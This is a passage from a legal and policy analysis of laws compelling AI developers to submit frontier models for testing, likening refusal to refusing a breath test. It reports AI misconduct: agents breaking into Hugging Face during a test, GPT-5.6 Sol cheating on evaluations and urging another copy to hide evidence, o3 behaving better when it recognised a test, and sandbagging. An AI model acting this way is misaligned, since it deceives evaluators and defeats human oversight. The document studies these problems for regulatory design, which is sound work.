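MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it doesn't require disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. The bill does cover unreleased models to some extent, because the duty to answer requests doesn't depend on release and the definition of a developer includes someone who starts a training run. But the department would have to know that an unreleased model existed, and the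 bill doesn't require anyone to announce one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which is the kind of use the department could easily miss.

### Reviews by the National Security Agency

Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a model's weights and the software to run them at least 21 days before release. The bill would punish a developer for refusing only if it released the model outside the company.

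The NSA would share its findings as voluntary guidance, which Larkfield could ignore. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the law firm King & Spalding describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The checkpoint would last 21 calendar days, or 15 working days, five fewer than Charnock and colleagues recommend even for black-box testing.

Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work out how to measure this. A capability threshold is better targeted than a count of operations, since a model's size does not determine how dangerous it is. But a developer already knows how many operations it used, while it may have to test a model to learn whether it crosses a capability threshold. Larkfield could run a weak test, conclude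 that its model fell below the threshold, and never contact the NSA.

Before suing for the penalty, the attorney general must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer could therefore release an untested model, sell it until the notice arrived, and then comply without paying anything. If it had published the weights, people would already have copied them, so withdrawing the model would achieve very little.

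The other problem is that the fine runs for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance, not for each day without access. If Larkfield missed the seven-day deadline and handed over the model a month later, it would keep paying until the NSA issued its guidance, so slow testing would increase the fine.

A separate Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would require access 45 days before release, giving testers more than 30 working days. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026.

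The American AI Security Act gives test results more force than Warner's bill does. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access and could extend its 30-day review only once. The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models are covered.

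If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects developers from endless delays, but it also gives them a reason to obstruct testing. Suppose Larkfield spends the first 20 days arguing about a secure connection and the next 20 supplying incomplete files. The NSA then has only 20 days left for a test it planned to run for 60. MeriTalk's account mentions no rule that pauses the deadline while a developer is stalling. The simplest remedy would be to start the testing period only when the NSA confirms that it has everything it asked for, and to give developers a quick appeal if they think the agency is asking for too much.

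### Denying access under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The organisation would assess whether the developer's safety framework and precautions are adequate, and report at least every six months.

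Section 5(e) requires the developer to give the organisation "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. Under section 5(p)(2), breaking section 5(e) carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer can therefore be penalised just for denying access, though it is doubtful that the same is true under the Illinois law.

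If Larkfield grew enough to qualify and refused to let its verification organisation run the model, it could argue, as in Illinois, that the organisation needs only documents. But the FRONTIER Act mentions systems as well as materials, and the organisation has to judge whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which would be hard to do from Larkfield's own test reports. After 60 days of refusal, Larkfield would face a penalty of at most $60 million, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would face at least that much. The attorney general could also ask a court to order access, and Larkfield would be in contempt if it defied the order.

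Someone would have to report the refusal, and the organisation may be reluctant to because Larkfield pays its fee. Under the bill, the organisation "may" refer violations to the attorney general but doesn't have to. However, it must describe any material limit on its access in its report, which goes to the under secretary and Larkfield at the same time. It can also lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An organisation that was lenient to keep one client would therefore risk its whole business, which makes this a better protection than Illinois offers.

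A similar rule applies to smaller developers that still count as "large", meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Section 4(c)(1) gives the auditor access to records, staff and systems, and violations of section 4 carry the same maximum penalty.

The bill's main weakness is timing. It doesn't require a test before release, so a model could be on sale for months before the next assessment. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The duty to hire a verification organisation also starts only a year after the first one with room for clients gets its licence, so it would never start if no organisation qualified.

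#### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could spend ten years in prison.

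Refusing access is not a ground for such an order. The secretary needs at least a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, and the evidence for that determination might be in the model that Larkfield has withheld. The European Commission has the same difficulty with interim measures. A refusal might still persuade the secretary to examine other evidence more closely, such as a whistleblower's account.

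#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

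The Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most in who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval gives developers more protection from a careless or politically motivated official. But a department that had been refused access would go to court with little evidence, and the judge might reasonably reject its request. Baker Botts does not mention a penalty for denying an evaluator access. If the draft has none, it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point.

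### Federal pre-emption

The US Constitution lets Congress override state laws, which is called pre-emption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing area expressly includes rules that a developer provide access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code for an assessment, so a state could not create its own offence of refusing that access.

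The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws the clause is aimed at: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The text is less clear, and a state could argue that its law survives because a duty already in force when Congress acts is not "new". States would also keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on people who use AI, and their laws protecting children.

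The bill could leave a gap between the two systems. Section 9 sets no later starting date, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year before they needed a published framework or a compliance audit. During that year, they might have weaker duties to the public than they have under California law now.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to satisfy fifty different regulators. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, said the United States should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through a patchwork of state laws. The three existing state laws are similar enough that this patchwork is still mostly a prediction, but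 it would become a real burden if ten states each required a separate test of the same model.

Trahan is rewriting the pre-emption clause. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audit where the federal rule was weaker, and add a duty to let auditors run the model. Developers would lose most of the uniformity that pre-emption was meant to give them, which may explain why Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

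### The debate over mandatory testing

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's main argument is that voluntary testing works only with developers who want to cooperate. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, his office's June response to President Trump's voluntary testing order, he acknowledges that responsible companies worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he does not trust that this will always be the norm. CAISI's record of voluntary tests can't show whether he is right, because it covers only companies that agreed to be tested.

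#### Delay

Some industry officials wanted shorter reviews even under Trump's voluntary order. Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its 60-day limit supports that claim for new models.

Updates are harder to handle. If Larkfield substantially modified its model four times a year, reviews of 30 days each would take up 120 days a year, or 240 with extensions. Larkfield could use some of that time for its own tests, but an update that repaired a security flaw might have to wait while criminals exploited it. The regulations could exempt urgent repairs and define a substantial modification narrowly, but a definition that is too narrow would let a developer submit a modest model and then improve it in small, unreviewed steps.

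#### Cost and trade secrets

According to a story carried by ArcaMax, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that it said could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The FRONTIER Act now lets developers impose security and confidentiality rules on verification organisations, provided the rules are narrowly tailored. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, under which developers can be required to hand over weights and training data, has no comparable protection, so the objection is much stronger against that bill.

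A size threshold addresses most of the concern about small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants mandatory reviews only for developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for training, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, the group wants to make passing the review a condition of government contracts. This penalty is milder than a ban on release, and it would affect companies that sell a lot to the government but not developers with no government customers.

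#### Competition with China

One argument against mandatory testing is that time and money spent on tests help Chinese developers catch up. Houchin made a version of this argument against state laws, not federal testing, and she supported a draft that included audits. Gottheimer replies that the United States can beat China and protect Americans at the same time. He has also proposed banning Chinese-developed models on government devices.

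How much a review slows American companies depends on how long it lasts and what else they are doing during it. A 30-day review that runs alongside a developer's own safety tests might delay the developer by a few days, while one that starts after those tests could delay it by the whole month. The size of a rival's lead matters too. In the statements cited here, neither the bills' sponsors nor their opponents estimate the delay or the lead. MIRI argues that a dangerous model built abroad would also threaten Americans, so it wants the bill to plan for international agreements.

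#### Who has the capacity to test

Gottheimer told an audience in Washington on 17 November that outside organisations can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is persuasive for weapons tests, which may depend on classified knowledge. A private evaluator can check whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen, but may not be allowed to know which detail a weapons programme still lacks.

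The government would also need many more testers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for every model above the bill's threshold, but does not specify a budget. Gottheimer's bill allows a model to be released if the government's testing is late, which suggests that its sponsors think the NSA might fall behind.

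The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using private organisations, but almost no organisation has the experience to qualify. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe ones. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. A workable compromise might have the government run the weapons tests and private auditors review a company's records and procedures.

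#### Licensing by another name

Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing, and critics can argue that compulsory testing amounts to the same thing. This objection fits some bills much better than others, because a licence normally depends on the government's approval. The American AI Security Act comes close to requiring approval, since a developer would generally need to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. Warner's bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are further from licensing. Under Warner's bill the developer may ignore the NSA's advice, and under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it must cooperate with testing but doesn't need to pass.

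The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including licensing requirements, and to develop options that could include nationalisation. Opponents of licensing therefore have good reason to see the testing program as a step towards it, and MIRI supports the bill partly because it sees the program the same way.

### After the November 2026 elections

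Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) listed no later action as of June 2026.
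- **Secure AI Development Act.** AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors in August. Warner, the bill's author, may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would improve its chances.
- **AI Safety Board bill.** It remains blocked, and supporters would have to start again in January.
- **American AI Security Act.** House leaders referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.
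- **FRONTIER Act.** It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte.
- **Anthropic's draft.** It was still an early, private draft in November.

The FRONTIER Act probably has the best prospects, because it has supporters in both parties and an author in the new majority. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed its June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Weaker pre-emption may win over some Democrats but lose Republicans who joined mainly to get rid of state laws.

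The Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a mandatory scheme, Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Hawley, a Republican senator, already supports compulsory testing. A new House caucus on AI safety, with a Republican among its three chairs and more than two dozen members, may help to find others.

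## How testing a model differs from testing a driver

Whether a refusal offence like the one for drivers would suit AI developers depends partly on how similar testing a model is to testing a driver. The two tests differ in at least eight ways, and not all of the differences favour the developer.

| | Testing a driver | Testing a model | Effect on the case for a refusal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
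| What the test measures | Alcohol in the breath | What a model can do with particular tools and a particular amount of effort | Weakens it |
| Legal threshold | A fixed number | No maximum score in law | Weakens it if a bad score brings an automatic penalty |
| Instrument | An approved type of machine | A set of tasks that evaluators keep revising | Weakens it |
| Time needed | Minutes | Weeks | Changes its form |
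| Who can run it | A trained police officer | A few specialist organisations | Changes its form |
| Whether evidence disappears | Alcohol fades within hours | The model lasts if the developer keeps it, but outsiders have little other evidence | Weakens the case for an instant answer, strengthens the case for an offence |
| Risk from the test itself | Almost none | Theft, leaks and accidents | Weakens it for the deepest access |
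| Faking the result | Difficult | Possible for the developer, and perhaps for the model | Changes its form |

### Measuring alcohol and estimating ability

A breath machine measures alcohol, and the risk of a crash rises with the amount in the driver's body. The English limit of 35 microgrammes is partly arbitrary, since a driver at 34 is hardly safer than one at 36. But two officers with working machines should get about the same reading from the same driver.

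Evaluators have to estimate a model's capability from its performance on tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a task, then tries the combination on a few practice tasks and adjusts it. Next, METR runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

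The result depends on choices at each step. A better scaffold or a larger processing budget can improve a model's performance. The human times come mostly from contractors with little background knowledge of each task, so METR thinks these times probably overstate how long an expert in the relevant job would take. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026).

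METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, and they differed only in how METR treated cheating. If a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass with cheating counted as failure, but fail with the cheating attempts excluded or counted as successes. Even the 11.3-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and a court should not convict a driver on an alcohol reading that uncertain.

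METR normally counts cheating as failure, which placed GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This rule is reasonable for measuring honest work, but a criminal would not care whether the model followed the instructions. METR also believes the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect the test's design.

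More tasks, especially long ones, would make the average more precise. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements in that range unreliable. But even a precise average could mislead a regulator, because a model with a modest average could still be reliable at the task the regulator is worried about. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeds on around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

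American states adopted alcohol limits before they adopted penalties for refusing a test. A refusal offence for AI would reverse that order, because governments would compel tests before agreeing on what counts as a bad result. The lack of an agreed limit is a good reason not to ban a model automatically because of its score, but a weaker reason not to require the test, since officials need results to work out where a limit should be. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes this approach, penalising refusal but not failure.

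### How much a clean result reassures

An imprecise test is still useful if it has a fair chance of finding something. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's new model can plan an attack on a power grid. If the model has that ability, the test will reveal it with probability s. If it doesn't, assume that the test never reports the ability by mistake. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

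0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8]

| Chance that the test reveals a real danger (s) | Chance that the test finds a danger | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | About 1% |
| 50% | 10% | About 11% |
| 20% | 4% | About 17% |

A clean result on the 95% test could justify telling the public that the model is probably safe in this respect, but a clean result on the 20% test could not, because it barely changes the odds. The 50% test still has a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a serious danger before release, which may be reason enough to require it. The government would then have to avoid presenting a clean result as a safety certificate.

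The developer partly controls s, since capping queries or supplying a version with safeguards might lower it from 95% to 20%. Penalizing only open refusal would therefore protect very little.

### Weeks of cooperation

A driver taking a breath test blows for several seconds. METR's evaluation of a model involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice, METR has to restart some runs because the software fails or a task needs repair. It then uses software and people to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. The process normally takes at least one to two weeks. For an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and fix problems with an unfamiliar connection.

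A developer thus has many opportunities to stop cooperating. Larkfield could agree on Monday and let the connection fail the following Thursday, after 600 of the 1,000 runs. An offence that covered only refusal of the original request would miss this, so the broader obstruction rules for drug factories are a closer parallel than the rules for the roadside test.

The longer timetable also removes the objection that compulsory testing leaves no time for legal advice. Canadian police need not let a driver call a lawyer before a roadside test, but a developer can consult its lawyers before the test and in the weeks that follow. This makes a penalty for refusing easier to justify.

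Few organisations can run such a test. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without published time horizons, and it attributed gaps in its coverage to limited capacity. A government that could compel testing would face the same shortage and have to choose which models to test. The government could not fairly punish a developer, by the reasoning in *Breault*, for missing a test that no evaluator was ready to conduct.

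### Evidence that lasts, if somebody keeps it

Alcohol leaves the body within hours, so a driver who delays long enough destroys the evidence. A model's weights are stored in files, and if the developer leaves them unchanged, an evaluator can test the same model a month later. A developer that believes a demand for testing is unlawful could therefore ask a judge to decide without making the test useless, as long as it doesn't release the model in the meantime.

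But the developer has to keep the model's files, the software that runs them, and the records of what the model did. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could not experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. For models, a duty to preserve evidence may matter more than a duty to answer immediately.

A developer's refusal can also hide much more than a driver's. A police officer can still testify that a driver who refused a test swayed or smelled of alcohol, but an outsider can't observe an unreleased model. Without access, officials may have only the developer's own documents and perhaps a whistleblower. This seems the strongest reason to make refusal an offence, and it applies even though the model's files could last for years.

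### Models that recognise a test

Noticing a breath test doesn't change how drunk a driver is, but a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it, even if its developer never told it to.

Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly, a sign of deception, less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested. The rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed such reasoning. In a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

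Reading a model's chain of thought does not reliably show whether the model has recognised a test. An analysis of the internals of Anthropic's Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic later used another technique and found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had not mentioned a test. Researchers have to interpret these internal signals, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

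The o3 experiment measured misconduct, not ability. There is less evidence on how much sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers ability scores. Apollo says that several older models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have been capable of deception since late 2024, and that researchers have seen such models sandbag in capability tests, but it gives no rate for current models. Apollo still advises evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box test. This assumption is cautious, and Apollo has an interest in it because its work depends on access, but an evaluator without access to a model's internals has no good way to disprove it.

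When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reasoned about its test environment. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, but said it might worry more if future models appeared much better behaved, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

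A refusal offence could not punish a model for sandbagging, and it would be unfair to convict a developer that had granted full access and did not know about the sandbagging. But the developer may have tools that reduce the problem. Anthropic tested some models while suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to equivalent versions of models. A developer that used such a version in its own tests but withheld it from an evaluator would be preventing the evaluator from running part of the test.

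### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen is an example of a company that submitted to a test and cheated on it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen a notice of violation, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) quote in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Software in certain cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect an official emissions test. Outside tests, the software made the emission controls less effective.

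Volkswagen's software monitored inputs that matched the parameters of the official test procedure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company couldn't have matched them so precisely if it had known less about the test. Regulators had good reasons to publish the procedure, since manufacturers needed to know what they had to achieve, but publishing it also helped Volkswagen cheat.

An AI developer could cheat with much less engineering. It usually knows when an evaluation is taking place, and the model normally stays on the developer's servers, so it could give the evaluator a different version without needing software to detect the test.

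A regulator can buy a car from a dealer and drive it on an ordinary road. Similarly, a regulator can open an anonymous customer account after an AI model's release and compare the model's answers with those from the official test. This could expose a crude substitution of one model for another, but it doesn't help before release, and the customer version may have safeguards that the tested version lacked.

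Developers could also give each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, propose checking a digital fingerprint of the model before testing. A matching fingerprint shows that the evaluator has the file the developer registered. Someone would still have to check that the developer's servers use that file to answer customers.

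#### Why a refusal penalty could encourage faking

A penalty for refusal would not have caught Volkswagen, and a poorly designed one could encourage others to copy it. Let R be the penalty for refusing, C the penalty for faking a result, and d the chance that someone discovers the fake. A developer that is determined to hide something, and thinks only about these penalties, will prefer faking whenever

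dC < R

Under the EU's rules, the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for refusing (R) or for faking (C). If it detects one fake in five, the expected fine is €60 million for faking and €300 million for refusing. To remove the advantage of faking through fines alone, the Commission would need the power to fine the company more than €1.5 billion, or 15% of its turnover. Prison sentences for the people responsible might deter them at a lower cost to the company. The other solution is to raise the detection rate, d, by giving evaluators access that makes fakes easier to detect.

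### Which kinds of access expose a fake

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues help show what such access would have to include. Their auditors were small neural networks called probes, which varied in size, access and data. The probes had three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories | More queries and a larger probe |
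| Detect whether a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the internal layer nearest the output |

In the fairness task, greater access reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap between the two groups can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from outside with enough queries.

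The model's yes-or-no answers alone were useless for detecting manipulation. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how well they separated honest responses from false ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. A probe that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also saw the number behind the answer, by 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained traces of what the model had really been asked.

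Those gains bring the average score to only about 0.69. Some combinations of access and data scored higher, but the average suggests that access to internals doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will catch a cheat. More queries also helped when the probe had access to more than the answer, but going beyond about 100 per model added little.

The lie-detection task is closer to a frontier evaluation because it used real language models. Access to a single internal layer raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 examples and no internal access. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. For this task, at least, a developer might be able to provide most of the benefit of internal access by sharing one layer instead of the whole model.

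However, the benefit varied by model. Using only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model also gained more than the others from deeper layers. A legal minimum that was enough for Gemma could be too low for Mistral's model.

The probes also did worse on unfamiliar types of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. On one new type, in which models choose a different answer under pressure, the scores for two of the language models were close to chance. More data often lowered performance on new types, and more access also lowered it for some types, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An evaluator with excellent access could therefore still miss a new kind of deception.

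Lawmakers have several reasons not to write these numbers into a law. The classifiers took five inputs each and were tiny compared with a frontier model. The researchers also created the manipulated responses themselves, so they could train the probes on examples with known answers, which an evaluator investigating a real developer would rarely have. Some of the reported scores, including the comparison between 100 and 3,000 examples, may also overstate the method's performance if they come from the best of 64 runs, as those in the paper's contour plots do. However, a better auditing method could perform better with the same access.

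None of the three tasks tested for a dangerous capability. The experiments support giving an evaluator internal access to check for faked results, but they can't show how much access an evaluator needs to find out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

### What deep access puts at risk

A driver can lose their licence over a breath test, but the machine can't injure them or copy anything valuable. Testing a model can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Sharing a model's weights for testing can also lead to a leak.

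In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, includes a matrix rating the risks of each kind of access. Some of its ratings follow.

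| Access given to the evaluator | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that stays open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
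| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest overall, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Querying the model is among the least risky kinds of access, but it still gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards. A developer therefore can't eliminate the danger by insisting on black-box tests.

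The evaluator's findings also need protection. The matrix gives test data and results a high rating for accidental exposure, since a report on how a model fails could guide an attacker. This is a reasonable ground for redacting details of an attack, but not for hiding that the attack worked.

The ratings come from research, public incidents and consultation with 39 experts, not from a count of evaluations that went wrong. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The matrix leaves out testing by government regulators, who might have better security than a small nonprofit but would attract more determined spies.

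These risks weaken the case for forcing a developer to hand over everything whenever an evaluator asks, but they do much less to justify refusing all access. A law could, like the EU's rules, require deeper access only when the test's purpose calls for it.

### Testing in the developer's offices or inside a chip

If evaluators work in the developer's offices, the weights never have to leave the building. Tlaie and Farrell preferred this arrangement in March 2025 but called it unfeasible for the time being, because no international authority could send inspectors into another country's AI companies and governments might suspect the inspectors of spying. On-site work by agreement has since become more common, as METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic show. But a regulator that wants to inspect a company abroad without its consent still faces these obstacles.

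A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the people who operate the machine. In principle, a developer could put its model in an enclave and an evaluator could add its questions, and neither could copy the other's material. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect this material, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. An early demonstration described by Bucknall and colleagues could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Computing directly on encrypted data would hide more, but in 2025 it was far from practical for large language models.

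Hurel and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures that are already available: passwords that expire automatically, extra identity checks, environments from which nobody can export the weights, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. They assign each measure to the developer alone or to both the developer and the evaluator. This makes it harder for a developer that has not set up its own protections to refuse testing on the grounds of poor security. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

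### Protecting the evaluator's questions

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their questions secret from developers. A developer that knows the questions might fix only the answers being checked, and questions about weapons may contain information that the government doesn't want a private company to have. When OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI puzzle test, the organisers used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

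Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy. Write P_M for what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E for what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The institute testing Larkfield's model may need the model's activations, while Larkfield needs to know that nobody is using the institute's account to steal the model. Query logs would reassure Larkfield, but they would also contain the institute's questions.

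The protections can therefore conflict. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but the EU's rules let the Commission require a developer to disable logging. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They suggest using a neutral intermediary that sees the whole process and tells each side only what it needs to know. It could keep the query logs, for example, and open them if it detected signs of theft. Developers would have to give up some control over the test, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

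Secrecy can also make it harder for evaluators to find problems. After an early audit by the team that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much of that help without seeing the evaluators' questions, by giving them more access to the model and more information about it. The evaluators would need more time, but the test would be harder to rig.

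Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted legal requirement could shift too much power to evaluators and seriously compromise a model's security. A developer ordered to send its weights to an office with poor security would have a better reason to refuse than almost any driver. If the evaluator offered to run the same test in the developer's building, that reason would mostly disappear.

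## Constitutional and human rights limits on compelled access

A company can argue that a demand for access violates its rights, even if a statute clearly authorises the demand. Companies have fewer rights than people do, but courts in the United States and the EU have let them rely on several.

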